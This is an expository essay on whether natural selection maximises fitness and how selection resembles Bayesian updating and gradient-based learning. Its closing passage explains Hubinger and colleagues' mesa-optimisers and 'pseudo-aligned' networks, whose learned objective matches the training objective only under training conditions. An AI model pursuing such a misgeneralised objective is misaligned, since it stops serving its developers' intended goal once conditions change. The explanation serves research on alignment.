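Mean fitness falls in every generation and ends at 1, although selection is the only force acting. If *p* is the cooperators' share, mean fitness is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which is lowest when there are no cooperators. The population settles in that state, which contradicts both claims about mean fitness.

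Fisher's theorem still holds here. By the theorem, selection raises mean fitness by 0.112 in the first generation, but mean fitness falls by 0.075. Fisher's defenders attribute the difference to a worsening environment, as in the hawk-dove game. Birch objects that selection caused this worsening by making defectors more common, so it is wrong to call only the positive part the effect of selection. Birch's objection seems right, and we need the total change to know where a population is going.

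Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, explain the well-known result that mean fitness never decreases under the replicator equation if payoffs are symmetric, meaning that the two animals in any pair always do equally well. They also point out that mean fitness depends only on the symmetric part of the payoffs. Suppose that a cooperator and a defector who meet have 2.5 offspring each, instead of none and five. Mean fitness is the same as before for every possible mixture, so Wright's landscape has not changed. But cooperators now do better than defectors in every mixture, and they take over. Selection moves the population up the slope it used to go down, so the shape of the landscape doesn't determine the direction of change.

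A population can also settle a little below the maximum mean fitness. In one of Bratus and colleagues' examples, three kinds of self-copying molecule form a ring in which each helps the next to multiply. With the rates they chose, the mixture settles at 33, 28 and 39 per cent. Mean fitness would be about 3 per cent higher at 27, 38 and 35 per cent, but a population that started there would move away.

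Defenders of maximisation can reply that each defector is still doing the best it can. In a population of defectors, every animal has one offspring, and an animal that switched to cooperating would have none. Each is therefore making its best response to the others, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Birch considers this the main advantage of talking about individual fitness instead of mean fitness. The same kind of reasoning successfully predicts the sex ratios of wasps.

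This reply preserves a real but weaker form of maximisation, since every animal can make its best response while all of them become worse off. A population also isn't guaranteed to reach such a state. Okasha and Paternotte (2014) note in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* that the replicator equation doesn't always lead a population to a strategy that would be stable once everyone had adopted it.

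### Moran's two genes

One could hope that mean fitness at least rises when each genotype has a fixed fitness. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran showed that this is not so when fitness depends on two genes. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists three results that Moran proved:

- mean fitness does not depend only on how common each version of each gene is;
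- the points where a population stops are not, in general, peaks or other level points of mean fitness;
- mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

Reshuffling genes can lower a population's mean fitness, as a simplified example shows. Each organism has one copy of each of two genes, which come in versions *A* or *a* and *B* or *b*. *A* works well with *B*, and *a* with *b*, so *AB* and *ab* organisms have a fitness of 1.2, while the mismatched types, *Ab* and *aB*, have a fitness of 1.0. Half of the population is *AB*, half is *ab*, and they mate at random. Half of all matings are then between the two types, and if the genes reshuffle freely, half of the offspring from those matings are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation is therefore mismatched, and mean fitness falls from 1.2 to 1.15, although every version of each gene is as common as before.

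In this case one could blame the reshuffling, because all the parents were equally fit and selection had no effect. Selection and reshuffling are harder to separate when the parents differ in fitness. A version of a gene spreads if its current carriers have more offspring than average, but those offspring may carry it in a worse combination. Moran concluded that the landscape Wright had described does not exist.

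### Sickle-cell anaemia and the streetcar

The claims about individuals fail in a case that involves only one gene. People with two copies of the sickle-cell version of the gene have severe anaemia. People with one copy are less vulnerable to malaria than people with none. Where malaria is common, the sickle-cell version therefore persists at a low frequency.

In an example with invented numbers, fitness is 1 for people with one copy of the sickle-cell version of the gene, 0.9 for those with none and 0.2 for those with two. Selection then holds the sickle-cell version at one ninth of all copies of the gene. At birth, about 20 per cent of people have one copy, 79 per cent have none and 1 per cent have two. Mean fitness is 0.911, and any change in the gene's frequency would lower it, so the population is on one of Wright's peaks even though about four out of five people lack the fittest trait.

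The claims about direction can also conflict. If everyone starts with one copy, half of their children will have one copy and the fittest trait, a quarter will have two copies and a quarter will have none. From there, selection raises mean fitness from 0.775 to 0.911 but lowers the share of children with the fittest trait from 50 to 20 per cent.

The biologist Peter Hammerstein answered such cases in 1996 with the "streetcar theory" of evolution. An evolving population, he wrote, is like a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before the final one. Genetic details determine the temporary stops, and at the final stop the population is at a Nash equilibrium.

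The sickle-cell equilibrium is temporary, because a mutation that gave full protection from malaria in one or two copies without causing anaemia would spread through the whole population. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, explains that an equilibrium can be stable against changes in the proportions of existing gene versions without being stable against a new one. From the 1980s onwards, Ilan Eshel, Marcus Feldman and others proved for a range of models that equilibria which resist all new gene versions correspond to evolutionarily stable strategies, which no rare alternative can beat.

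These theorems make the streetcar theory the best-supported defence of individual maximisation, but they describe the final stop and don't show that populations reach it. To get there, a population needs mutation to supply the right variants and an environment that stays the same for long enough. Eshel and Feldman themselves expected populations in a newly colonised habitat to be near a temporary stop. Birch adds that, under this theory, selection alone has no tendency to maximise fitness, because mutation must also remove the genetic obstacles.

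Grafen's links between selection and optimality assume no mutation, so he cannot use this reply. He instead excludes the sickle-cell equilibrium by defining equilibrium so that even a hypothetical gene could not spread, and he has admitted that this seems to contain "an element of evasion".

### Stable minima and cycles

Selection can also lead a population to a point where its common type is the *least* fit. If a bird population feeds mostly on medium-sized seeds, for example, selection favours medium-sized beaks until almost every bird has one. By then, the birds are competing so hard for medium-sized seeds that one with a slightly larger or smaller beak does better. Selection has moved the average beak to a fitness minimum and holds it there, at least for a while. Theorists call this an evolutionary branching point, because the population may then split into large-beaked and small-beaked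 types.

Such a point is stable in the usual mathematical sense, because a population that starts nearby moves towards it. Hammerstein could again call it a temporary stop, since any mutant with a slightly different beak can spread. But the example shows that a population can evolve towards a state and stop there even if that state isn't good for its members.

Some populations keep cycling between types, as in rock-paper-scissors. Type A outcompetes B, B outcompetes C, and C outcompetes A. Each type does better than the one it replaces, but after three replacements the population is back where it started. Biologists have reported this pattern in the mating strategies of lizards and in laboratory bacteria. It is Birch's main evidence against the claim that selection reliably moves populations towards the fittest individual traits. The claim might still hold in most cases, but Birch points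 out that we can't use Grafen's theorems to work out how common the exceptions are, because the theorems are equally true of populations that cycle.

### Chance

All these counterexamples assume populations so large that chance does not matter. In real populations, the number of offspring that carry a gene also varies by chance, so gene frequencies change randomly, a process called genetic drift. Drift is strongest in small populations, but it can eliminate a new mutation in a population of any size because the mutation starts as a single copy. If offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, a mutation that raises its carriers' expected number of offspring by 1 per cent still dies out about 98 times out of 100.

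In the 1960s, biologists measured how fast molecules evolve and how much they vary within species. According to Van Cleve, the results led to the neutral theory, in which selection affects many mutations so weakly that what happens to them depends mostly on drift. Because of drift, a biologist cannot assume that selection is responsible for an animal's DNA or any one of its traits, though drift doesn't refute claims about what selection does by itself.

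Chance can even make stronger selection less effective. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) models a population in which outward traits, shaped partly by genes and partly by luck, determine which of the young survive. When selection is very strong, the few survivors are those whose luck made them look better than their genes, and the best genotype is never among them. Weakening selection then makes the population adapt faster, and if selection weakens past a certain threshold, the best genotype always survives. The paper compares this to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

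### Peaks out of reach

The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev challenges biologists' usual assumption that a population will reach at least a local peak, a genotype fitter than all its neighbours, in a reasonable time. The model in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) favours hill-climbing, since every genotype has a fixed fitness and every step is uphill. Each point in the landscape is a genotype, and its neighbours differ from it in one gene. With *n* genes in two versions each, there are 2ⁿ genotypes.

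This assumption is correct if the same version of each gene is better whatever the other genes are, and any uphill path then reaches the peak in at most *n* steps. But a mutation may help alongside one version of another gene and do harm alongside the other. Uphill paths can then wind back and forth, undoing earlier changes.

Kaznatcheev used earlier results about the simplex method, a standard algorithm for planning problems, to show how slowly a population can reach a fitness peak. In some landscapes with *n* genes and a single peak, every genotype has an uphill path to the peak of fewer than *n* steps, but a population that takes random uphill steps misses the short path. The expected number of steps grows roughly as *e* raised to a multiple of the cube root of *n*, so having eight times as many genes roughly squares the number of steps.

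On landscapes with many peaks, there are starting points from which *every* uphill path is exponentially long, even when each gene's contribution depends on only two other genes. Computer scientists generally assume, but have not proved, that some local search problems have no fast solution. If they are right, no evolutionary process can quickly find a local peak on all such landscapes, even with sexual reproduction or several mutations at once.

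Wright worried that populations could get stuck on a low peak with higher ones out of reach. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) separates that problem from a less familiar one, which is that reaching any peak can take exponentially long. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues similarly found that on many landscapes, the time a population needs to find a gene sequence with a new function grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even if selection favours sequences that come close.

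Some indirect evidence suggests that real landscapes can be hard. Kaznatcheev's *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution* showed that on a hard landscape the advantages of nearby mutants must shrink along a power law rather than exponentially. Lenski's bacteria have improved along a power law for tens of thousands of generations. This fits the theory but does not confirm it, since other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

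Nobody knows how common hard landscapes are in nature, and Kaznatcheev calls this an open empirical question in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019). The proofs concern worst cases, and by 2013 experimenters had measured landscapes of at most nine genes, too few to tell. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (2026) instead studies which patterns of interaction between genes let uphill search find a local peak efficiently.

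Kaznatcheev's argument is consistent with the claims about direction, because fitness in these landscapes always rises. But it undermines the common assumption that a species is already at a peak, since a species could keep improving for as long as it exists, even in a constant environment.

### Genes that spread at their carriers' expense

The counterexamples so far have involved genes that spread because their carriers have more offspring than others, but some genes spread even though their carriers have fewer. An animal with two different versions of a gene normally passes each to half its eggs or sperm. In meiotic drive, one version gets into more than half, for instance by disabling the sperm that lack it.

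Suppose a driving gene gets into 90 per cent of a carrier's sperm and eggs but reduces the carrier's number of offspring by 20 per cent. While the gene is rare, it leaves 0.8 × 0.9/0.5 = 1.44 times as many copies as an ordinary version, so it spreads. If two copies do no more harm than one, it eventually takes over. Every animal then has two copies and 20 per cent fewer offspring than its ancestors did, and the gene no longer has a transmission advantage because no other version remains. In general, a rare driver spreads if its share of a carrier's sperm and eggs, multiplied by the carrier's relative fitness, is more than one half.

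Flowering plants provide another example, which Wilson discusses in reviewing Okasha's book. Some plants make no pollen because of genes in their mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of their cells. Mitochondria pass to the next generation through seeds, not pollen, so these genes lose nothing without pollen, and they gain if the plant makes more seeds instead.

One can still describe these cases as maximisation, but the maximiser is now each gene, which behaves as if it were trying to leave as many copies of itself as possible. The plant no longer looks like an agent pursuing its own fitness, because some of its parts work against it.

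### Organisms and "Mother Nature"

Okasha uses such cases to explain when it is reasonable to talk about organisms as agents. His main requirement is what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that an organism's traits evolved because they contributed to a single goal, the organism's fitness. A wolf's legs, teeth and hearing meet this condition, and the wolf also pursues prey and changes its behaviour when the prey does. The sterile plant meets the condition less well, so Okasha treats its lack of pollen as a goal of the mitochondrial genes and not of the plant.

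Okasha is much more wary of treating selection itself as an agent, a "Mother Nature" who picks the best designs. Such an agent would have to choose good outcomes reliably, and in the models selection does not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each defector looks like a sensible agent with a clear goal. But selection replaces a population of cooperators with defectors, which a Mother Nature who wanted animals to have many offspring would never do.

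Conversely, Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, points out that nature may seem to maximise something even if most individuals do not. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, for example, mean fitness is at its peak although most people lack the fittest trait. So evidence that animals behave like good decision-makers does not show that the process that produced them is one, or vice versa.

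Wilson doubts that unity of purpose is enough to decide when an organism can be treated as having goals. If the unity has to be complete, hardly any organism qualifies, since many carry some genes that spread at the others' expense. If partial unity is enough, a biologist could just as well say that the plant tolerates its mitochondria, and it becomes unclear when to switch from the plant's goals to the gene's. Wilson suggests that unity comes in degrees, which seems right. There is still a useful difference between a wolf, most of whose genes can spread only if it has cubs, and the process of selection, which has no such common interest.

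Other philosophers distrust even talk of organisms as agents. Peter Godfrey-Smith has accused biologists who see strategies everywhere of "Darwinian paranoia". Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, reports Daniel Dennett's reply that the charge was brilliant propaganda against a useful way of thinking, with few examples to support it. Veit agrees that the supposed dangers of this way of thinking had received too little analysis, and tries to analyse them.

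### Spandrels

In 1979 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin published a famous criticism of biologists who explain every trait as the best solution to some problem. They began with the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up its domes. Spandrels are a by-product of resting a dome on arches, but the mosaics in these spandrels fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them.

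Traits can be by-products too. Blood is red because the molecule that carries its oxygen is red, so the colour needs no separate explanation. Gould and Lewontin also argued that a trait may have evolved under different pressures from the ones its present use suggests, and that it may stop improving once it is good enough. They thought biologists were too quick to divide an animal into separate traits and invent an optimum for each.

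*The eureka fallacy of optimization*, a blog essay from December 2025, applies the same criticism to linguistics, social science and physics. It argues that people see optimisation partly because they find it a satisfying explanation. It does not reject all such explanations, but argues that they need evidence that optimisation is taking place, whereas many scientists assume it and then show that the facts fit.

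Brette argues that an optimiser needs a criterion before it starts, while evolution changes the criterion as it goes. The colour vision of bees suits the flowers they visit, but the flowers' colours also evolved to suit the bees. Brette also thinks people give selection too much credit for good designs. If we change 1 per cent of the bits in a computer program at random, it will almost certainly stop working, however carefully we pick the best results. Selection works in organisms only because a fair number of mutations leave them functioning, and Darwin's theory does not explain why they do.

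These criticisms are strongest against explanations that someone made up after seeing the trait, and weaker against Hamilton's predictions about sex ratios, which other biologists tested later.

### Principles with conditions

Birch proposes that biologists stop looking for a universal principle and look instead for principles that hold under stated conditions. The rule about symmetric payoffs is one example. *Mathematical Model of Evolution of Non-Degenerate Replicator Systems* (2026) develops another for populations in which the interactions between types change much more slowly than their proportions do. It treats the slow change as a search for the interactions that give the highest mean fitness, and in four model systems the search also makes the population resistant to parasites. Because the model assumes this maximisation, it shows what would follow from it but gives no reason to think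 that real populations behave this way.

Birch argues that biologists can also use conditional principles to reason backwards. Sceptics say we should seldom expect fitness to reach a maximum, because it does so only under special conditions. But if a trait turns out to be close to the best available, something like those conditions probably held while it evolved, and biologists can look for signs of them in how the species mates and how it inherits the trait.

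Most ecologists cannot check the conditions in advance, because they do not know which genes lie behind the behaviour they study. They rely instead on what Grafen named the "phenotypic gambit", the bet that they can predict how a trait will evolve without knowing its genetics. Birch thinks the bet is a good way to generate hypotheses, but that a hypothesis is not knowledge until someone has checked that the genetics allow it. Okasha and Paternotte say that if research based on fitness maximisation keeps succeeding, its success justifies it, rather than a theorem. On this view, evidence from the wasps gives a biologist little support for treating another animal's behaviour as optimal, so the biologist has to test the assumption again on that animal.

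## The view that selection is a form of learning

Some researchers argue that selection and learning share one mathematical form, setting aside the question of whether selection maximises fitness. On this view, "optimiser" refers to a way that populations, beliefs and neural networks all change. It does not imply an agent, and the change need not end at a maximum.

### Selection and Bayes' rule

Suppose a population consists of three types that copy themselves. By the replicator equation, we multiply each type's share by its fitness and divide by mean fitness, which here is 0.8:

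| Type | Share | Fitness | Share × fitness | Next share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising the probabilities of competing hypotheses when new evidence arrives. Suppose we have a bag that is one of three kinds. Red balls make up an eighth of the balls in an A bag, a quarter in a B bag and half in a C bag. We think our bag is an A with probability 0.6, a B with probability 0.3 and a C with probability 0.1, and then we draw a red ball. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance of drawing red from that kind of bag, then divides each product by their total, 0.2. The new probabilities are 0.375 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.25 for C.

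The two calculations are the same operation. The fitnesses are four times the chances of drawing red, but only the ratios matter. If the fitnesses stay the same for another generation, or if we put the ball back and draw red again, C rises to 47 per cent.

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, noticed this match independently. A type's share corresponds to a hypothesis's probability before the evidence, the type's fitness to how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence, and mean fitness to the overall probability of the evidence.

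One can measure how much a population "learns". Statisticians measure the information gained from evidence by how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and by that measure the population in the table gains about 0.2 bits in one generation. Frank's (2012) *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* shows how to rewrite the variance in fitness, the central quantity in Fisher's theorem, as a symmetric version of this measure. He thinks that information is the more meaningful quantity and that biologists have wrongly treated variance as such. Other evolutionary forces can destroy the information gained through selection, and at equilibrium the gains and losses cancel out.

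### Fitness as a forecast

In *Redefining Fitness*, Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025) make the strongest claim that selection is a form of learning. They propose defining a type's fitness as proportional to the probability the type assigns to the state of the environment that occurs. One of their examples has two types and two states of the environment. Each type has a fitness of 2 in the state that suits it and 0.5 in the other. They read these values as a forecast in which each type assigns a probability of 80 per cent to the state that suits it and 20 per cent to the other.

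If the first state does occur in 80 per cent of generations, the first type grows by about 52 per cent per generation in the long run, while the second shrinks by about 34 per cent. In general, the type whose implied forecast is closest to the real frequencies grows fastest. Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that the governing principle of selection is to maximise the information a population's make-up carries about its environment. Selection matches Bayes' rule exactly only in asexual organisms with one copy of each gene, and only when no other evolutionary force is acting.

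*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) identifies a further problem with reading fitness as a forecast in two-player games. On this reading, each strategy is a hypothesis that assigns a probability to each of the opponent's possible moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always has a higher payoff, the "defect" hypothesis would have to assign every move a higher probability than the "cooperate" hypothesis does. This is impossible because each hypothesis's probabilities must add up to 1.

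A different payoff rule, based on the logarithms of the opponent's probabilities, allows a Bayesian reading of every game, but it reverses the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperation takes over. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues were modelling an agent that plans its moves, but the same argument applies to defining fitness as a forecast. If long-legged wolves leave more cubs than short-legged ones in every kind of year, their advantage can't come from a better forecast of which kind of year it will be. We could keep the Bayesian reading by adding a kind of year that never occurs and treating short legs as a bet on it, but we would learn nothing about wolves by doing so.

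### Which way the analogy runs

Shalizi shows that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, and calls it an "extra simple case" of that equation. A hypothesis's fit with the evidence doesn't depend on how strongly anyone believes it or its rivals, whereas fitness in a population can depend on the other members, as a defector's depends on how many cooperators there are. Bayesian updating also never produces a new hypothesis. Many populations under selection therefore don't behave like Bayesian learners.

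Shalizi used the analogy with selection to find out what happens when all of a Bayesian learner's hypotheses are false. Under the conditions he sets out, probability concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, just as selection in a fluctuating environment favours the types with the highest long-run fitness. This reduces diversity among the hypotheses, as selection does in a population.

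### Lande's equation

Biologists often study traits that vary continuously, such as leg length, and do not know the genes behind them. Russell Lande's equation from the 1970s describes how selection changes the averages of several such traits:

Δ*z̄* = *G* ∇ln *W̄*

Here *z̄* is the list of trait averages and *W̄* is mean fitness. The gradient, ∇ln *W̄*, lists how steeply the logarithm of mean fitness rises with each average. *G* is a table of the traits' genetic variances and covariances.

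Suppose that in a population of wolves, log mean fitness rises by 0.1 for each extra centimetre of leg and doesn't depend on body weight. If the genetic variance in leg length is 4, average leg length rises by 0.4 centimetres in a generation. If the genetic covariance between leg length and weight is 3, average weight also rises, by 0.3 kilograms, although selection doesn't favour heavier wolves. If leg length had no genetic variation, neither trait would change, even though selection favours longer legs.

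Engineers usually train neural networks by gradient descent. A program calculates how the network's error would change if each of its adjustable numbers changed slightly, then moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Lande's equation has the same form, except that its steps go up the gradient instead of down. Genetic variation takes the place of the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, but it can also turn the step away from the steepest direction. Newton's method similarly multiplies the gradient by a table of numbers, calculated from the curvature of the error surface.

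One difference is that an engineer chooses the learning rate, while a population has whatever variation mutation and past selection have left it. Another is that the slope for the wolves is a statistical relationship between leg length and the number of surviving cubs, which nobody calculates. The equation is an approximation that works best when the relationship between trait and fitness is close to a straight line over the range of traits in the population. It can also fail where fitness depends on what other animals do, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

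### Frank's force-metric-bias law

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits selection and a wide range of learning methods into one formula:

Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*

The symbol *θ* stands for the quantities that change, such as a population's average traits or a network's adjustable numbers. The force, *f*, is the slope of performance, and the metric, *M*, rescales the step in each direction. The bias, *b*, covers changes from other sources, and *ξ* is random noise.

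The first two terms come from the Price equation. Its selection term, a slope multiplied by a variance, becomes *Mf*, and its transmission term becomes *b*. Frank adds the noise. Lande's equation contains only *Mf*. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a random sample of the data, is mainly a force with some noise. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps, introduces a bias. Adam, a widely used training method, has momentum and rescales the step for each number separately, so it uses all the terms.

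Frank says the law is "not an empirical hypothesis". It is a way of dividing any change into parts, so no experiment could refute it. His more substantial result is that selection changes the shares in the way that gives the greatest immediate gain in performance of any change of the same length. But the formula for length gives a change in a rare type's share more weight than an equal change in a common type's. Selection's step is the best possible only by that measure and only for the current generation.

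Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that we can use the law to classify a training method but not to identify which evolutionary process, if any, would carry it out. The noise is the clearest example, because Frank does not derive it from genetic drift.

### Deriving training methods from evolution

Grimmer starts from a model of evolution and derives training methods from it. In this model, organisms reproduce asexually, a genotype is a list of continuous numbers, and its fitness does not depend on how common it is. Mutations follow a bell curve centred on the parent's genotype, so they do not depend on what would be useful.

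The first theorem concerns a group of descendants whose genotypes form a small bell-shaped cloud. As long as the cloud is narrow compared with the bends in the fitness landscape, it stays approximately bell-shaped. Its centre moves up the gradient of log fitness by an amount proportional to the variance within the cloud. If the group starts from one individual, there is no variance, so the centre does not move in the first generation. Mutation then adds the same amount of variance in each generation, so on a constant slope the second step uphill is twice as long as the first.

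Eventually the cloud becomes too wide for the approximation to hold, so Grimmer's second theorem follows a randomly chosen part of it. The random choice adds noise to the position of the centre, which looks like genetic drift. The variance that the choice removes determines the size of this noise. If the cloud's variance stays constant, for example, the variance of the noise in each generation equals the variance that mutation adds.

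With noise of this kind, stochastic gradient descent and many versions of Newton's method become valid simulations of the model. Adam needs a small change first, because its momentum term has no counterpart in the model. This result is stronger than a resemblance between formulas, because it shows that certain training methods can simulate an idealised asexual population. It does not show that wolves, which mate and compete with one another, evolve by any of these methods.

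Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, treats evolution as "covariant" gradient ascent, meaning that the equation has the same form whichever coordinates describe the traits. He measures distances between organisms by the population's own variation, so a change counts as short if the population varies a lot in that direction. He justifies this choice by the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that fits the known facts and assumes the least beyond them. In this geometry, the change predicted by Lande's equation is always in the direction of steepest ascent.

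The proof assumes that one can place genomes in a smooth space, that small genetic changes have small effects on traits, that offspring resemble their parents on average, and that fitness is nearly linear across the population. Much of the result follows from the proof's definition of distance. In Lande's equation, a population moves furthest in the directions in which it varies most, and under this definition distances in those directions are short.

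Vanchurin also asks which learning algorithm evolution uses. In his framework, the answer depends on how the population's variation relates to the random fluctuations in selection. One relationship would correspond to simple gradient descent and another to methods like Adam. The question is open because biologists have measured the variation but not the fluctuations. Measuring the fluctuations would require following a population over many generations and separating selection from chance.

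### Mutation as an experiment

*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) argues that the identity between selection and Bayes' rule no longer holds once there is mutation. A Bayesian learner who gives a hypothesis a probability of zero can never come to believe it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero, but a population with no long-legged wolves can still acquire some by mutation. The identity also requires an infinitely large population, so it leaves out drift.

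A defender of the Bayesian view can partly reply with a 2017 result by Akyıldız, which Iacovacci cites. The result is that the replicator equation with mutation matches the prediction step of a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for tracking something that changes unseen. Before each new observation, the method moves some probability between hypotheses in case the truth has changed, much as mutation moves some of the population from one type to another. But a good tracking method moves probability at the rate the world changes, and DNA copying errors need not occur at that rate.

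Iacovacci proposes that evolution is better understood as causal inference, which means finding out what an intervention does. Each mutation is a natural experiment in which the mutant offspring receives the treatment and its otherwise genetically identical parent is the control. The difference in their fitness is the mutation's effect. Selection then tends to keep mutations that help or do no harm.

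The central theorem splits the change in mean fitness into a part due to selection and a part due to mutation:

Δ*w̄* = Var(*w*)/*w̄* + E(*wτ*)/*w̄*

Here *w* is a type's fitness, *w̄* is mean fitness, and *τ* is the average effect of mutation on the fitness of that type's offspring. In the earlier example of two types of bacteria, selection alone raised mean fitness by 0.0091 in the first generation. If one offspring in a hundred has a mutation that lowers its fitness by 0.1, *τ* is −0.001 for both types, and the rise is 0.0081.

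Mathematically, this is the Price equation applied to fitness. Iacovacci adds the conditions under which the mutation term measures a cause. Mutations must occur regardless of whether they would be useful, and one organism's fitness must not depend on the others'. The second condition excludes the hawk-dove game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and inclusive fitness. The theory also covers only asexual organisms with one copy of each gene, living in a constant environment.

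The proposal includes a role for mutation, which the Bayesian analogy leaves out. But "inference" is still a metaphor, because nothing in the population compares the mutant with its parent or records the result. Drift also eliminates most new mutations that help only slightly, so whether a single mutation survives is unreliable evidence of whether it helps.

### A test of selection as a learner

If selection is a way of learning, we can ask how good it is. *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues, 2023) compared it with a program that uses Bayes' rule explicitly. The task was to find out which of two types, A or B, was twice as fit as the other. In every trial, A was the fitter type.

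The researchers modelled selection as a Moran process, which keeps the population size constant. At each step one individual has an offspring, with fitter types more likely to reproduce, and the offspring replaces an individual picked at random. The population had 1,000 members, initially half type A and half the other type, with no mutation. The researchers treated A's share of the population as the population's confidence that A was fitter, and the majority type as its verdict.

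The Bayesian program kept a separate probability that A was fitter. Before each step, it calculated which mixture of A and B would make the next birth and death most informative. It then ran one step from that mixture and updated the probability.

In 12,000 trials of each, the Bayesian program's confidence levelled off after roughly 100 steps, while A's share of the Moran population took roughly 10,000. Selection therefore learned more slowly, but A's share fluctuated much less from trial to trial than the program's confidence did.

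A single step shows why the speeds differ so much. If the population is evenly split, a step that adds one A and removes one B is twice as likely if A is the fitter type as it is if B is. That step raises the program's probability that A is fitter from 50 to 67 per cent, but it raises A's share of the population only from 50 to 50.1 per cent.

The best program's advantage in accuracy seems to come from choosing informative mixtures, which a natural population cannot do. Bayes' rule alone did not make the verdicts more accurate. Over the first 150 steps, a Bayesian program that observed an ordinary Moran process reached about as many wrong verdicts as the population's own majority. Another program, which tested mixtures at random, did worse than the Moran population.

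The comparison also favours the program because it was given the only two possibilities at the start. In a population of 1,000, 10,000 births are only about ten generations. Miller-Dickson and colleagues conclude that selection is not an optimal way to extract information about which type is fitter. As the fitter type takes over, the population moves away from the mixtures that would provide the most information. The researchers speculate that selection's slowness may protect a population from settling on the wrong type too soon.

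### Matching equations and having an objective

This literature often conflates the claim that selection and learning obey the same equations with the claim that selection has an objective, as a training program does. The first claim is true under the conditions above, but it does not imply the second.

The replicator equation describes how the shares of any whole change when its parts grow at different rates. Suppose someone has 60 per cent of their savings in a fund that halves in value, 30 per cent in one that stays level and 10 per cent in one that doubles. Their savings are now split 37.5, 37.5 and 25 per cent, the same as the population and the beliefs about the bag, although the savings have not learned anything and have no goal.

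In most learning algorithms, Frank notes, someone supplies a measure of performance, which the program uses to work out the next state. The Price equation instead starts with the states before and after and defines fitness as the ratio between them. A training program therefore has its objective before training starts, and an engineer can replace that objective with another. In a population, fitness summarises which organisms survived and bred. Grimmer writes that fitness gradients are "what selection implicitly and automatically computes", but no part of the population stores the result of such a computation.

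One could ask only whether some quantity always improves, without requiring that an objective be represented anywhere. In Grimmer's model, selection pushes towards higher log fitness. For cases where fitness depends on the mix of types, Harper proposes a different quantity, the distance between the population's current mix and a stable one, measured in units of information. If a stable mix exists, this distance keeps falling once the population is close enough to it. In a continuous-time version of the hawk-dove game, the distance shrinks as hawks spread, although every animal ends up with fewer offspring. But we can calculate the distance only after working out where the population will settle, so it doesn't independently explain why the population goes there.

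A population that keeps returning to the same mix of types, as in rock-paper-scissors, lacks even this weaker kind of objective. Any quantity that depends only on the mix returns to its starting value when the mix does, so it cannot rise throughout the cycle, even though the replicator equation holds at every step.

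## Brains as inner optimisers, or as carriers of evolved routines

A single wolf may have an objective even if a population of wolves does not. A wolf that gives up one chase to go after a slower deer seems to have compared two options and picked the better. On one view, evolution has produced new optimisers, each with its own objective. On a rival view, a wolf carries routines that worked for its ancestors, and biologists should explain its behaviour by those routines rather than by anything it tries to maximise.

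Supporters of both views agree that animals' brains do not represent fitness as a goal. They disagree about what brains contain instead, and partly about what "optimiser" means.

### Base optimisers and mesa-optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues worked out the first view for machine learning. They call the program that trains a neural network the base optimiser, and the measure it uses to adjust the network the base objective. The trained network may do its task by rules of thumb, or it may run its own search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. They call a network that searches in this way a mesa-optimiser, and the standard it uses to compare options its mesa-objective. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because this inner optimiser is one level below the base optimiser, which is the outer one.

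A mesa-optimiser is not a small agent living inside the network. It is the network itself, if the network works by searching.

Two lines of mathematics describe how the levels relate:

chosen *θ* = the *θ* that maximises E[*B*(*π*(*θ*))]

*π*(*θ*) = the *π* that maximises E[*M*(*π*, *θ*)]

Here *θ* is the network's adjustable numbers, and *π* is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. *B* is the base objective, *M* is the mesa-objective, and E is the average over situations. The second line means that a network with given numbers follows the policy that scores highest on its own objective. This is an idealisation, since a real network might search badly. The first line means that training picks the numbers whose policy scores highest on the base objective.

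Training scores only a network's behaviour, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour get the same score. Suppose a program earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. A program that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will do equally well. They will behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Hubinger and colleagues call the program that seeks red things "pseudo-aligned", because its objective matches the base objective only under the training conditions.

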